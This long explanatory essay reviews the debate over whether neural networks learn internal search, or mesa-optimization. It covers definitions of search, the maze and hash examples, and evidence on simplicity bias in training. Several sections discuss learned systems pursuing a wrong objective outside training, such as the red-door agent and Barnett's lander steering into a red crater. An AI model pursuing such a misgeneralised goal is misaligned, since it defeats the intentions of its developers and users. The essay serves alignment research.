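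The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which closes the loophole. A starting string as long as a hash has 2^256 possible values, far too many for any table to cover. The player wins by choosing a sequence of letters that gives a result whose first bit is 1. About half of all sequences do, so choosing at random wins half the time. A player who chooses at random until the last turn and then computes both possible results wins 75% of the time. Looking ahead over the last two turns raises this to about 94%, and over the last three to more than 99%.

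The critic agreed that the game was a counterexample, but said they had meant the claim to apply to "realistic" tasks, which they did not yet know how to define. Later in the thread they became less sure they had needed to concede, because a network could memorise the answers in the limit and might get some accuracy even without memorising them. The second suggestion is hard to accept for the version with random starts, because a network that did better than chance without computing any hashes would have found a weakness in SHA-256, and one that computed the hashes for both letters and picked the better result would be searching.

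Limiting the claim to realistic tasks weakens it, because without a definition of "realistic" its defenders could dismiss any counterexample as unrealistic. The restriction still makes some sense, because most tasks on which people train networks have regularities that heuristics can exploit, as when chess positions that look alike call for similar plans, while the hash game has none. Some real work does resemble the game. Bitcoin miners, for instance, try enormous numbers of inputs to find ones whose hashes start with a long run of zeros, but no one would choose a neural network for that job.

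### Learning, and a child's puzzles

One commenter suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The critic replied that people learn reasonably well without "search", and so do meta-learned models, which are trained on many related tasks so that they adapt to a new one without further weight changes. The critic added that this depends on how loosely one uses the word "search".

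The critic did not count ordinary gradient descent as search when the training data contain the right answers, because it just follows the slope of the error, much as a person might follow instructions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, does look like search when rewards are rare, because the system has to try many things before it earns one. The critic doubted that this kind of training would achieve much. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, treat gradient descent as a standard example of an optimizer, so some of the disagreement was about vocabulary.

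The commenter who had raised machine learning answered by describing how their daughter played logic puzzles. She started each new game by trying moves at random and undoing the ones that failed, much like the tree search in AlphaZero. She did this with the pieces on the board, whereas the parent often did it mentally. With practice she began to recognise solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw a new level. When the levels got harder or changed in character, her intuitions stopped working and she went back to trial and error.

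The critic accepted that solving a puzzle with known rules seems like search, because the player can simulate each move. They added that people usually lack a good model of the system they are dealing with, and then they need something other than search.

Both sides can use the puzzle example. The child falls back on search when her heuristics fail, which is how Hubinger and colleagues expected search to help in new situations. But heuristics replace search wherever she has enough experience, and a network in training gets far more practice than any child. Which part of the example is the better guide depends on how often a deployed network encounters situations its training did not prepare it for.

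### Capable systems without a separate objective

The critic thought it plausible that trained systems would have broad capabilities and could use them in fairly new areas, much as mesa-optimizers would. But the systems would not consist of "two clean parts", an objective and a set of capabilities for pursuing it. In situations unlike those in training, such a system might therefore not be pursuing any single obvious objective.

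The critic's picture complicates the red-door example from the 2019 paper. The agent might have some habits that favour red things, some that favour doors, and some that lead it towards the ends of corridors, rather than a single objective. In a maze with blue doors, its behaviour would depend on how these habits interacted, and an engineer looking inside it for a stored goal might find none. The critic was not sure what would happen with such systems, but said that this "seems like it undercuts the mesa optimization story".

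When asked for an example, the critic pointed to people. Humans don't seem to have one objective they optimize for, and even people who think hard about their goals tend to be uncertain what those goals are. Someone might want to have a family and then decide to devote their life to public service because it is more fulfilling. The critic suspected that systems without the split would be more efficient, mainly because humans and animals don't seem to have it. But the critic was unsure, because engineers may build something easier to interpret than evolution did, which would favor a clean separation.

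This evidence from humans is no stronger than the evolutionary analogy that Hubinger and colleagues used to argue the other side. It does show that broad competence can exist without a fixed, explicit goal, since people are broadly competent and apparently have no such goal. Whether gradient descent leads to the same result is a separate question.

Lacking a clear objective would not make a system safe, and the parent worried about this case. A system as untidy as a person might follow its rules for years and then change, like someone who reads something on the internet and decides to become strategic. The parent asked whether engineers could force trained systems into two clean parts, if doing so were safer and not much less efficient. The critic didn't know whether it would be safer. They said they were forecasting what training would produce by default, not claiming that the result would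 be safe. Such systems might be more dangerous because their objectives change, or safer if people could persuade them to adopt goals similar to human ones.

### Barnett's switching agent

In January 2020, Matthew Barnett developed the idea of misdirected competence without an objective. He described an agent that repeatedly observes the world, decides which of several known situations it is in, and carries out the actions it has learned for that situation. It does not rank possible actions by any internal criterion.

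His example was a simulated lunar lander from Gym, OpenAI's collection of practice environments. If the landing pad is always red during training, the agent may learn to respond to the colour, although a pair of flags actually marks the pad. When the red ground is to its left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. It swaps the settings when the red is to its right, and runs both at 35% when the red is directly below. If the lander is then placed above a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater.

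Barnett warned that calling the agent mistaken about where the pad is treats it too much like a person. The agent correctly detected the red ground, but the programmers didn't want it to go there. So nobody should expect better information to fix the fault. The result resembles the failure in the red-door example, though the lander does not use search.

A lander with three rules poses little threat, and Barnett accepted that a reader might think only searching agents could cause a real catastrophe. He replied that the same outer loop could choose among a vast range of subroutines, including ones that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental barrier to an agent becoming highly competent if it had enough of them.

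A commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris is search, because it normally involves comparing routes. The commenter argued that the agent could support Barnett's case only if none of its subroutines searched over actions, and that such an agent probably couldn't compete with agents that search at least as much as humans do. The commenter withdrew the objection after seeing that Barnett had already allowed subroutines to search. Barnett's point was that the failure came from the outer loop, which only used the route finder as a tool.

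Hubinger disagreed. He thought Barnett had described ordinary optimization, with a list of cases selecting the objective. Barnett asked him to consider a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say this person maximizes the chance of being a doctor in the worlds with heads and a lawyer in the worlds with tails, but Barnett found that unnatural. By the same method, someone could describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of outputting whatever its program outputs.

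Barnett thought the difference mattered in practice because a tool for inspecting networks might rely on the agent having a well-defined objective, and would then fail on agents like his. Hubinger considered a fixed list of cases easy to read and worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization, as human objectives seem to. He still thought an agent needs optimization to develop capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain".

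Barnett's example shows that an agent can competently do the wrong thing without a single stored goal. It is much weaker evidence that heuristics alone can reach high performance, because he answered the worry about competence by appealing to subroutines that search.

### Shah's later statements

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, has defended a similar view of heuristics for years. In the newsletter, he agreed with Barnett's post that powerful agents could follow heuristics without doing search, and noted that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing.

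Some of Rohin Shah's early statements sound like the opposite view. In August 2019 he spoke to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. According to the summary in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he thought that gradient descent was simple and inefficient, so training would have to produce a mesa-optimizer to do sophisticated learning. He later wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) would involve mesa-optimization if it came from deep learning.

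These statements are compatible with his doubts about search if "mesa-optimizer" can mean any trained system that goes on to learn for itself. A system could learn for itself without ranking options by an explicit objective, as the critic in the 2019 thread said of humans. AI Impacts also recorded that Shah believed less in crisp formalizations of intelligence than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did.

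In 2022 Shah made the narrower doubt explicit in an exchange with Wentworth, who was then drafting his post on general-purpose search. Wentworth had proposed finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a goal the engineers chose. Shah gave two reasons to doubt that such a process would exist. He thought its existence was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour, so he gave it a low prior probability. He also thought that search is computationally inefficient compared with heuristics, and that training would select very strongly for efficiency.

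He pointed out that a model that can do 10^15 calculations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good plans to consider. By the earlier measure of selection, picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million supplies about 20, so whatever proposes the million plans has to supply the other 312.

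Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be thinking only of brute-force search, and repeated his argument that general methods can produce the heuristics needed. Shah said he had efficient methods in mind too, and asked which of two designs Wentworth meant. In one, the whole system is a search with a single fixed goal. Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with heuristics specific to that goal, which would make it hard to redirect. In the other, the system formulates subgoals and calls a search routine to solve them, much as Barnett's outer loop called its route finder. Shah did not count this design as a mesa-optimizer, because he couldn't see what its objective would be.

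Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind, with a search that also calls itself on smaller problems. Shah had not been thinking about the recursion. He conceded that a trained system could plausibly have this structure and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it. He still expected systems to be much more closely tuned to the areas they had trained on, with search playing "a more cursory role".

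Another commenter later called Shah's remark about efficiency ironic, citing OpenAI's o-series models, which spend extra computation reasoning before they answer. Shah stood by the remark. He had expected for years that early powerful AI would be expensive to run, and he thought it obvious that a system could get better results by thinking longer. He considered this very different from a system having an explicitly represented goal that engineers could find and replace.

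The o-series weakens one simple version of the objection, that training would never favour spending much computation on each answer. But it doesn't show how the models use the extra computation, which could go into applying learned heuristics many times. Shah agreed that engineers could redirect such systems by changing the prompt, and noted that this was already true of any chatbot. If it remained true of superintelligent systems, he said, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem, which he considered plausible. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have an explicit goal inside a search, and was uncertain about the superintelligent systems that might follow.

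## What counts as search

The critic in the 2019 thread denied that gradient descent counts as search, but whether it does depends partly on how "search" is defined. Some writers use the word only for procedures that try out many options, and others use it for any method that solves a wide range of problems. As a result, they have reached opposite conclusions about the same network.

Hubinger and colleagues chose a narrow meaning of search because a system that selects by a criterion has what Hubinger called on AXRP "an objective of sorts", and they assumed that search provides enough structure to make that objective coherent. In a footnote they admitted that they did not know whether a system needs search for this, or whether search is enough.

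### Selection and control

Abram Demski questioned the narrow meaning in *Selection vs Control* (June 2019), a reply to the posts that became the paper. He argued that "optimization" covers two different kinds of process.

A selection process can try any of its options, gets a score for each one it tries, and returns the best it has found. Trying one option does not spoil the others, and only the final result matters. Gradient descent works like this during training, where a network can perform terribly for a million steps as long as it ends up good.

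A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly ten routes and keep the best. Each adjustment counts and changes which ones are still possible. A thermostat, which is a simpler controller, measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, without trying several settings and comparing the results.

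The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, a choice that Demski thought "isn't obviously right". It sensibly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent internal target. Guided missiles are a harder case. Demski wasn't sure how real ones work, but supposed that a missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. Such a missile would represent an objective and reason about how to achieve it, but it would have no goal in the paper's sense because it wouldn't compare alternatives.

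A chess program is a controller in the game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many before it plays one. It therefore meets the paper's definition. Demski thought systems start to resemble agents before they reach this stage.

Demski tried several ways of making the distinction exact and found exceptions to each. For instance, control doesn't always involve earlier choices changing the later options. A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but Demski still called this control, because the gambler keeps every loss. Search programs also contain control, because each evaluation uses computing time and a good program has to choose well which option to examine next. Demski ended the essay "still somewhat confused" about the distinction.

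The distinction between search and control matters for the variety argument because the toy model measures run-time optimization in bits, and a controller can supply bits too. Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to end up at any temperature within a 32-degree range. A thermostat that keeps the room within a chosen one-degree band produces an outcome that had a 1 in 32 chance, which counts as 5 bits of optimization. It does this in each new room, whatever the starting temperature, without comparing alternatives. Demski cautioned that such figures depend on what one assumes would otherwise have happened. Still, if the toy model is right that varied tasks favour work done at run time, that work could be control rather than search.

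### Between brute force and stored answers

Demski (2021) argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that search has no clear boundary, and arranged problem-solving methods along a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. An example that covers this range is the problem of a farmer who has 100 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle.

- Brute force tries every whole-metre width from 0 to 50 and keeps the best of the 51.
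- Heuristic search tries the widths that look promising and skips most of the others.
- Binary search checks whether the area is still growing at the middle width, discards the wrong half of the range, and repeats. It needs about six checks.
- Calculus finds the width at which the area stops growing, which is 25 metres, without trying any widths.
- A decision tree asks a few questions about the length of the fence and gives a width that is roughly right.
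- A lookup table holds the answer for each length of fence it has stored.

Demski saw no need to decide where search stops, and proposed covering all of these methods. He used the term "mesa-controller", from an earlier post on learned learning, for any learned policy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it searches. He reasoned that a policy that searches and one that doesn't are equally worrying if they are equally effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

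Demski also distinguished the two parts of the 2019 definition, search and an explicitly represented objective. A calculus-like method can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to make a plan without searching. He thought this separation might be the critical feature, because there is little reason to expect a system without it to pursue any one wrong goal consistently.

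Richard Ngo pointed out that the term "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy. Demski accepted this and proposed excluding policies that are totally "myopic", such as a question-answering system with no aim beyond its current answer, but he was not sure how to define myopia.

### Vendrov and Wentworth

The ambiguity became pressing in August 2022, when Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argued that run-time search takes too much computation for training to favour it. By "search" he meant evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, which Demski calls selection. He treated search as a matter of degree, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers, and a thermostat is not search-like at all.

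Wentworth replied that this was "definitely not" what he meant by search. He meant general problem solving, as in his post on general-purpose search. He regarded listing actions and checking their consequences as only one way to do it, and a wildly inefficient one.

When Vendrov and Wentworth compared their definitions on particular algorithms, both counted A* and gradient descent as search, but for different reasons. A* is a standard route-finding method that always extends the route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Vendrov counted both algorithms because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. Wentworth counted gradient descent because it accepts a very broad class of objectives and returns a point that scores well. He added that almost none of its work consists of directly evaluating the consequences of actions.

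Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about whether Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving simultaneous linear equations, counts as search. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it combines the equations to eliminate one unknown, which gives x = 7 and then y = 3. A method that evaluated candidates would instead try pairs of numbers until one satisfied both equations. Vendrov thought it "quite strange" to call elimination a search, since it computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities, and he pointed out that Wentworth's definition included it. Wentworth did not dispute the point, and said he used "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" as near-synonyms.

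Wentworth and Vendrov also disagreed about how search-like human reasoning is. Wentworth observed that human problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and he considered this an advanced form of search. Vendrov estimated that they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and called their reasoning "not very search-like". If Vendrov is right, humans, the best-known example of a mesa-optimizer, hardly qualify as one under his definition.

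Another commenter complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. The reply was that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes a lookup table for a thousand mazes, but it does not clearly exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves an unlimited number of problems of one type. Wentworth gave no rule for how broad a class of problems a method must solve to count as search.

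The clearest disagreement was over AlphaZero's network. One commenter was sure that the network performs search even with the programmers' tree search switched off, and called it probably the clearest example among current systems. Vendrov expected that it did not, though the case confused him because training teaches the network to imitate the results of a search. Neither had looked inside the network, and they agreed that they were probably using different definitions. Vendrov then said that by search he roughly meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially in situations unlike training. This moved him away from Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour.

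Vendrov's and Wentworth's predictions could therefore both be largely true. Training might disfavour networks that evaluate many candidate solutions but favour networks that solve a broad class of problems by direct methods, as Gauss-Jordan elimination does for systems of linear equations.

### Search mixed with heuristics

A trained network may not contain any procedure as tidy as these examples. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, thought researchers should stop expecting a separate search module. They compared a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to search a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of such search. With more time, the grandmaster would examine a few lines and skip most others.

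They expected networks to use a similar stack of heuristics that borrows parts of various search methods. A transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers, so to repeat one step of a clean search it would need a new copy in each layer, which wastes space. They made testable predictions, such as that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit, should not rediscover the textbook methods. They predicted the same for networks trained on mazes and chess.

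Hobbhahn and Peigné did not think it meaningful to ask whether transformers "truly" perform mesa-optimization. A generous reading of the definition of mesa-optimization might include even attention layers, which scan many inputs and give some more weight. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected search-like abilities to grow gradually as models become more powerful, with no point at which a network starts to search.

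Researchers who looked for search inside networks also had trouble defining it. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, saw an advantage in the 2019 definition, because some procedures unambiguously qualify. But when they tried to describe the more general kind of computation that worried them, they concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, thought the project had such serious conceptual problems that it might not be worth pursuing.

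### Five ways through the maze

The table compares five policies on the thousand mazes from earlier, each 20 by 20 squares with a route of 60 moves. The comparison assumes that all the walls in each maze join up and that the corridors are one square wide. The sizes are rough, invented figures. The last three columns apply the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, Demski and Vendrov, and Wentworth. The verdicts in those columns are inferences, since none of these writers judged the five policies.

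| Policy | Bits to write down | Squares visited per maze | Search in the 2019 sense? | Selection among candidates? | General problem solving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored routes | 120,000 | None, one look-up | No | No | No |
| Wall-following rule | 1,000 | Up to 738 | No | No | Arguable: any finish, but only connected walls |
| Learned heuristics (200 rules of 50 bits) | 10,000 | About 60 if no rule misleads | No | No | Arguable: depends how widely the rules work |
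| Heuristic-guided search (A*) | 4,000 | About 60 to 400 | Yes | Yes, but less so as the guide improves | Yes |
| Exhaustive search outward from the start | 3,200 | Up to 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by brute force |

The guided search is short here because its guide is the straight-line distance to the finish. If it used the 200 learned rules as its guide, it would need about 13,000 bits, more than the rules alone. Hobbhahn and Peigné would expect a trained network to fall between the rows for learned heuristics and guided search.

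The wall-following rule is the shortest policy in the table. At each square the walker turns right if possible, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and otherwise turns back. It remembers only the direction it is facing. Because the walls join up, the corridors contain no loops, so the walker goes along each corridor at most once in each direction. Of the 399 links between the 400 squares, it crosses the 60 on the route once and the other 339 at most twice, so it makes at most 738 moves.

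This rule neither stores nor compares routes, yet it solves every maze of this kind, including mazes not in the training data. So a policy can be shorter than the stored routes without being a search. Success on new mazes shows that a network did more than memorize, but it could be using any of the other four policies.

The walker follows the same path as a depth-first search, which explores one branch to its end before trying the next. Vendrov gave depth-first search as a central example of search, so one could object that the rule is search too. But a depth-first search keeps track of the branches it has tried and can abandon one without affecting its final answer. The walker keeps no such record and must physically walk out of every dead end. In Demski's terms, it is a controller. If a network applied the rule internally to a map of the maze and then output the route with the detours removed,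 it would be much less clear whether the rule counts as search.

Engineers could tell some of these policies apart by changing the mazes. If they detached a block of walls from the rest, a walker following that block could circle it forever without reaching the finish, while both search procedures would still reach it.

### What each definition leaves of the 2019 claim

If "search" means comparing candidates, as it does for Hubinger and colleagues and for Vendrov, the claim that learned search compresses well holds only where no direct rule is both as short and as good. The hash game with random starting strings meets this condition. Vendrov allowed that randomized mazes might too, since they offer few shortcuts, but the wall-following rule shows that shortcuts are easy to overlook.

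Wentworth's definition makes the claim easier to defend. He argued, plausibly, that compactness and variety favour general methods, and under his definition a general method can count as search even if it compares nothing. But such a method may have no goal of its own. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for example, solves whatever equations it is given. The red-door example depends on the network carrying its own objective from the training mazes into new ones, so this version of the claim would need a further argument to support the paper's safety worry.

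Under Demski's inclusive category, the claim is almost automatically true for agents that act over many steps, because successful training produces competent policies by definition. The category includes both the agent that steers to red objects and Barnett's lander, but belonging to it does not imply anything about how either works inside. On Hobbhahn and Peigné's view, the question is how much of a network's computation resembles search, and the claim becomes that this share grows as models become more powerful.

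## Which kind of simplicity training favours

Under any definition of search, the compression argument works only if training favours short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every base optimizer to have a simplicity bias, and thought one could arise even without an explicit penalty for complicated solutions.

As evidence that training favours simplicity even without an explicit penalty for complexity, *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Those experiments measured simplicity mainly by how much a list of the network's outputs can be compressed, whereas the maze example measures it by the length of a program. A bias towards simple functions therefore does not necessarily favour search.

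### Four measures of simplicity

The debate uses at least four measures:

- **Program length.** A policy is simple if a short program computes it, which is what Kolmogorov complexity measures.
- **Share of weight settings.** A policy is simple if a large share of all possible settings of the network's weights produce it.
- **Weight norm.** A policy is simple if the network can compute it with small weights. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
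- **Gate count.** A policy is simple if a small circuit of elementary logical operations, such as AND and OR, computes it.

Program length favours search most clearly. In the earlier illustration, a maze search took 3,200 bits regardless of the number of mazes, while storing a thousand routes took 120,000 bits. But program length ignores running time, so it also favours absurdly slow searches. Ivan Vendrov suggested in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the shortest sorting program is probably "bogosort", which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Sorting ten different cards this way takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

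Measuring simplicity by gate count can reverse the result for the mazes. A program can repeat a step 60 times with an instruction a few characters long, but a circuit has no loops and needs 60 copies of the step. To extend a maze search by one move, the circuit needs about eight gates per square, four to check for an open passage from a neighbour the search has already reached and four to combine the results. With 400 squares and 60 moves, that is 192,000 gates, not counting those that trace the route back. A table needs roughly 20 gates to recognise each maze and 60 to output its route, or 80,000 gates for a thousand mazes. On these rough figures, search becomes smaller than the table at about 2,400 mazes, instead of 27. Hubinger and colleagues went further and conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

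In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weight norm that fits the data exactly, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by one weight each and adds the results, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, including (2, 0) and (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which has the smallest norm, about 1.41. Someone counting weights would call (2, 0) simpler because it uses only one, but gradient descent doesn't reach it. The linear regression result doesn't show whether a search would have a smaller norm than a set of heuristics, and weight norm has no obvious connection to search.

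### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied what share of weight settings produces each function. Their small network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function here is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible lists, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings, without any training, and counted how often each function came up.

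If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They compared these probabilities with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

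Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 1,024.

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable in general, so the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how much a string can be shortened by referring back to earlier patterns in it. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and with how sensitive its output was to changes in the input, so several measures of simplicity roughly agree at this small scale. A larger network that classified 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern under another complexity measure.

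The functions in this experiment are far too small to test the claim that learned search compresses well. Listing all of a function's outputs takes only 128 bits, while the illustrative maze search takes 3,200, so a procedure of that size could not compress any of these functions.

### Whether gradient descent has the same preference

Trained weights are not random, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the training data. SGD is the usual version of gradient descent and estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption by training networks to zero training error many times and recording which functions resulted.

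They compared these frequencies with a Bayesian calculation. It starts with the probability of each function under random weights, removes every function that gets a training example wrong, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For example, if only two functions fit the data and random weights produce one 99 times as often as the other, the calculation predicts the more common one in 99% of training runs.

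The predicted and actual frequencies matched closely across several network designs and datasets. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and isn't the main source of inductive bias. On this account, the preference for simple functions comes mostly from how the network's design turns weights into functions. SGD still differs from the calculation in smaller ways.

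Joar Skalse, who worked on both this study and the 2019 paper, presented the research to AI safety readers in *Why neural networks generalise* (December 2020). One commenter called the work strong evidence that researchers should look to network design instead of SGD for inductive biases, but wondered whether longer training would make SGD look less like random sampling. The commenter later said the first-order match was good and the importance of the remaining effects was unclear.

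In the early work, researchers couldn't vary the strength of the simplicity bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) by using tanh networks, whose bias towards simple functions weakens as the random starting weights get larger. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs and tested them on the other 64.

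Nearly 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining answers. On simple target functions, the strongly biased network did much better than chance and markedly better than the weakly biased one. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the number of functions at each level of complexity with the probability of each function. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit. These effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous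 that most random networks were still complex. A simplicity bias therefore has to be very strong to matter, and its strength can depend on ordinary choices such as the type of unit and the size of the starting weights.

The strongly biased network also typically learned a function simpler than the target. A network with such a bias might likewise learn a simpler rule that fits all its training mazes instead of a search procedure. *Nature Communications* published a version of this research in 2025, but its Boolean functions still have 128 answers, as in 2018, so it doesn't test an algorithm as large as search either.

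### From common functions to short programs

The bound on probability implies that a function produced by many weight settings has a short description, but not that every function with a short description is produced by many weight settings. Skalse explained why in the comments on his post, using an older result called the Levin bound. Suppose random weights produce some function one time in 1,024. If common functions are given short codes, as common letters are in Morse code, this function gets a code of about ten bits. A program can reproduce the function from those ten bits and a description of the network's design, so the function must have a short description.

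The compression argument depends on the reverse claim, that if a function has a short description, many weight settings produce it. Skalse gave a counterexample. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has one of the shortest possible programs, but a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, has great difficulty learning it for numbers written in binary. A network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably generalise to even ones, and one trained on numbers in a certain range fails outside that range. Skalse's explanation is that "the n'th input neuron is equal to the n'th output neuron" has no simple representation in such a network. He said the same of recognising palindromes.

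A maze search depends on a similar regularity. Its program is short because it applies one rule for extending a route to every square. A fully connected network cannot store the rule once and reuse it, so it would have to learn a separate copy for each square and each step. A convolutional network, however, applies the same weights at every position in an image, and a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step. Hubinger and colleagues thought recurrent networks more likely than others to become mesa-optimizers because they can carry out a wider range of computations. How short a search program stays in a network therefore depends on the network's design, as Skalse's examples would suggest.

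Skalse's critics also questioned whether "short program" was the right description of the bias. One commenter thought smoothness, where similar inputs get similar outputs, was closer. Smoothness helps a network fill in the gaps between training examples, but doesn't necessarily help with other kinds of prediction. Skalse thought Kolmogorov complexity was relevant, though he agreed that not every function with a short program is easy for a network. Another critic objected to using binary functions, because most tasks have continuous inputs, and turning a task into a list of answers discards the distances between them. The reply was that different complexity measures usually give similar rankings, so the small experiments were informative even if they didn't capture everything.

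Vendrov raised a different problem in the comments on his own post. A commenter had argued that training would tend to find behaviours with short descriptions because they take up more of the space of possible weights. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is just an N × N grid of weights, whose behaviour generally has no description shorter than the grid itself. Some simpler behaviours each take up more of the space than any single complex one, but a randomly chosen grid will almost certainly produce none of them. He concluded that the pressure towards short descriptions was infinitesimal. Mingard and colleagues found a much stronger pressure in their networks, but Vendrov's example shows that having many weights does not guarantee it.

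### Double descent and larger models

Hubinger relied on a different kind of evidence, double descent, which he still cited in his 2021 interview. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as a model grows, its errors on new examples can fall, rise, and then fall again once it is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. They called the point at which it can first do this the interpolation threshold.

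In December 2019, Yang, Barak and colleagues reported the pattern in a range of modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*, with longer training as well as with larger models. In some cases, quadrupling the training data made results worse. Fitting more data takes a larger model, so adding data can move a model that was well past the threshold back towards it.

Hubinger explained the results in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*. At the threshold, perhaps only one realistic model fits the data, so the inductive bias of training cannot affect which model training finds. Beyond the threshold, many models fit, and the bias determines which one training finds. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the research, gives the same intuition and says that SGD is led to good models "for reasons we don't yet understand".

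Rohin Shah, in a comment on Hubinger's post, illustrated the effect with linear regression. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 1), but the training data give the answer for the input (−1, 3) as 3 instead of 2, and the answer for (0, 1) as 0 instead of 1. Only the weights (−3, 0) fit both examples. If the second example is removed, many pairs of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm, (−0.3, 0.9). On new inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is 17 with both examples and 1.7 with only the first. The "simple" solution here is the one with the smallest weight norm, regardless of program length.

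Later that month, in *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), Hubinger argued that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, the larger ones generalise better, so if the inductive biases of SGD are approximately a preference for simplicity, the larger ones must be simpler. He presented this as a reply to anyone who thought simplicity would stop mattering as models grew. If he was right, his argument also weakens the claim, made by the critic in the 2019 thread, that a larger version of a model that searches might not search.

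Hubinger's claim that larger models are simpler referred to something like "essential complexity", which he had no way to measure. He did not mean that they have fewer weights, or even lower Kolmogorov complexity, since their weights contain a lot of noise. He inferred simplicity from performance, reasoning that if two models fit the data equally well, Occam's razor implies that the one that generalises better is simpler. This makes the conclusion hard to use in the compression argument, where search is supposed to be simple by a measure that doesn't depend on how well it generalises.

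John_Maxwell, a commenter on the second post, thought people should stop using the word "simple" here. He noted that penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. Even if search procedures and the functions that SGD finds are both compressible, it doesn't follow that SGD finds search procedures, just as cats and dogs both being mammals doesn't make a cat likely to be a dog. A preference for smoothness might even disfavour search in mazes, where closing one corridor can change the whole route.

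Other readers doubted that double descent was typical. The commenter samsamoa pointed out that it disappears if engineers stop training when performance on held-out examples stops improving, and said that engineers do this in all realistic settings. A reviewer of the first post noted that in image classification the effect mostly vanishes unless researchers deliberately mislabel some training images. The reviewer thought it better to treat double descent as a plausible hypothesis than as a fact about modern machine learning.

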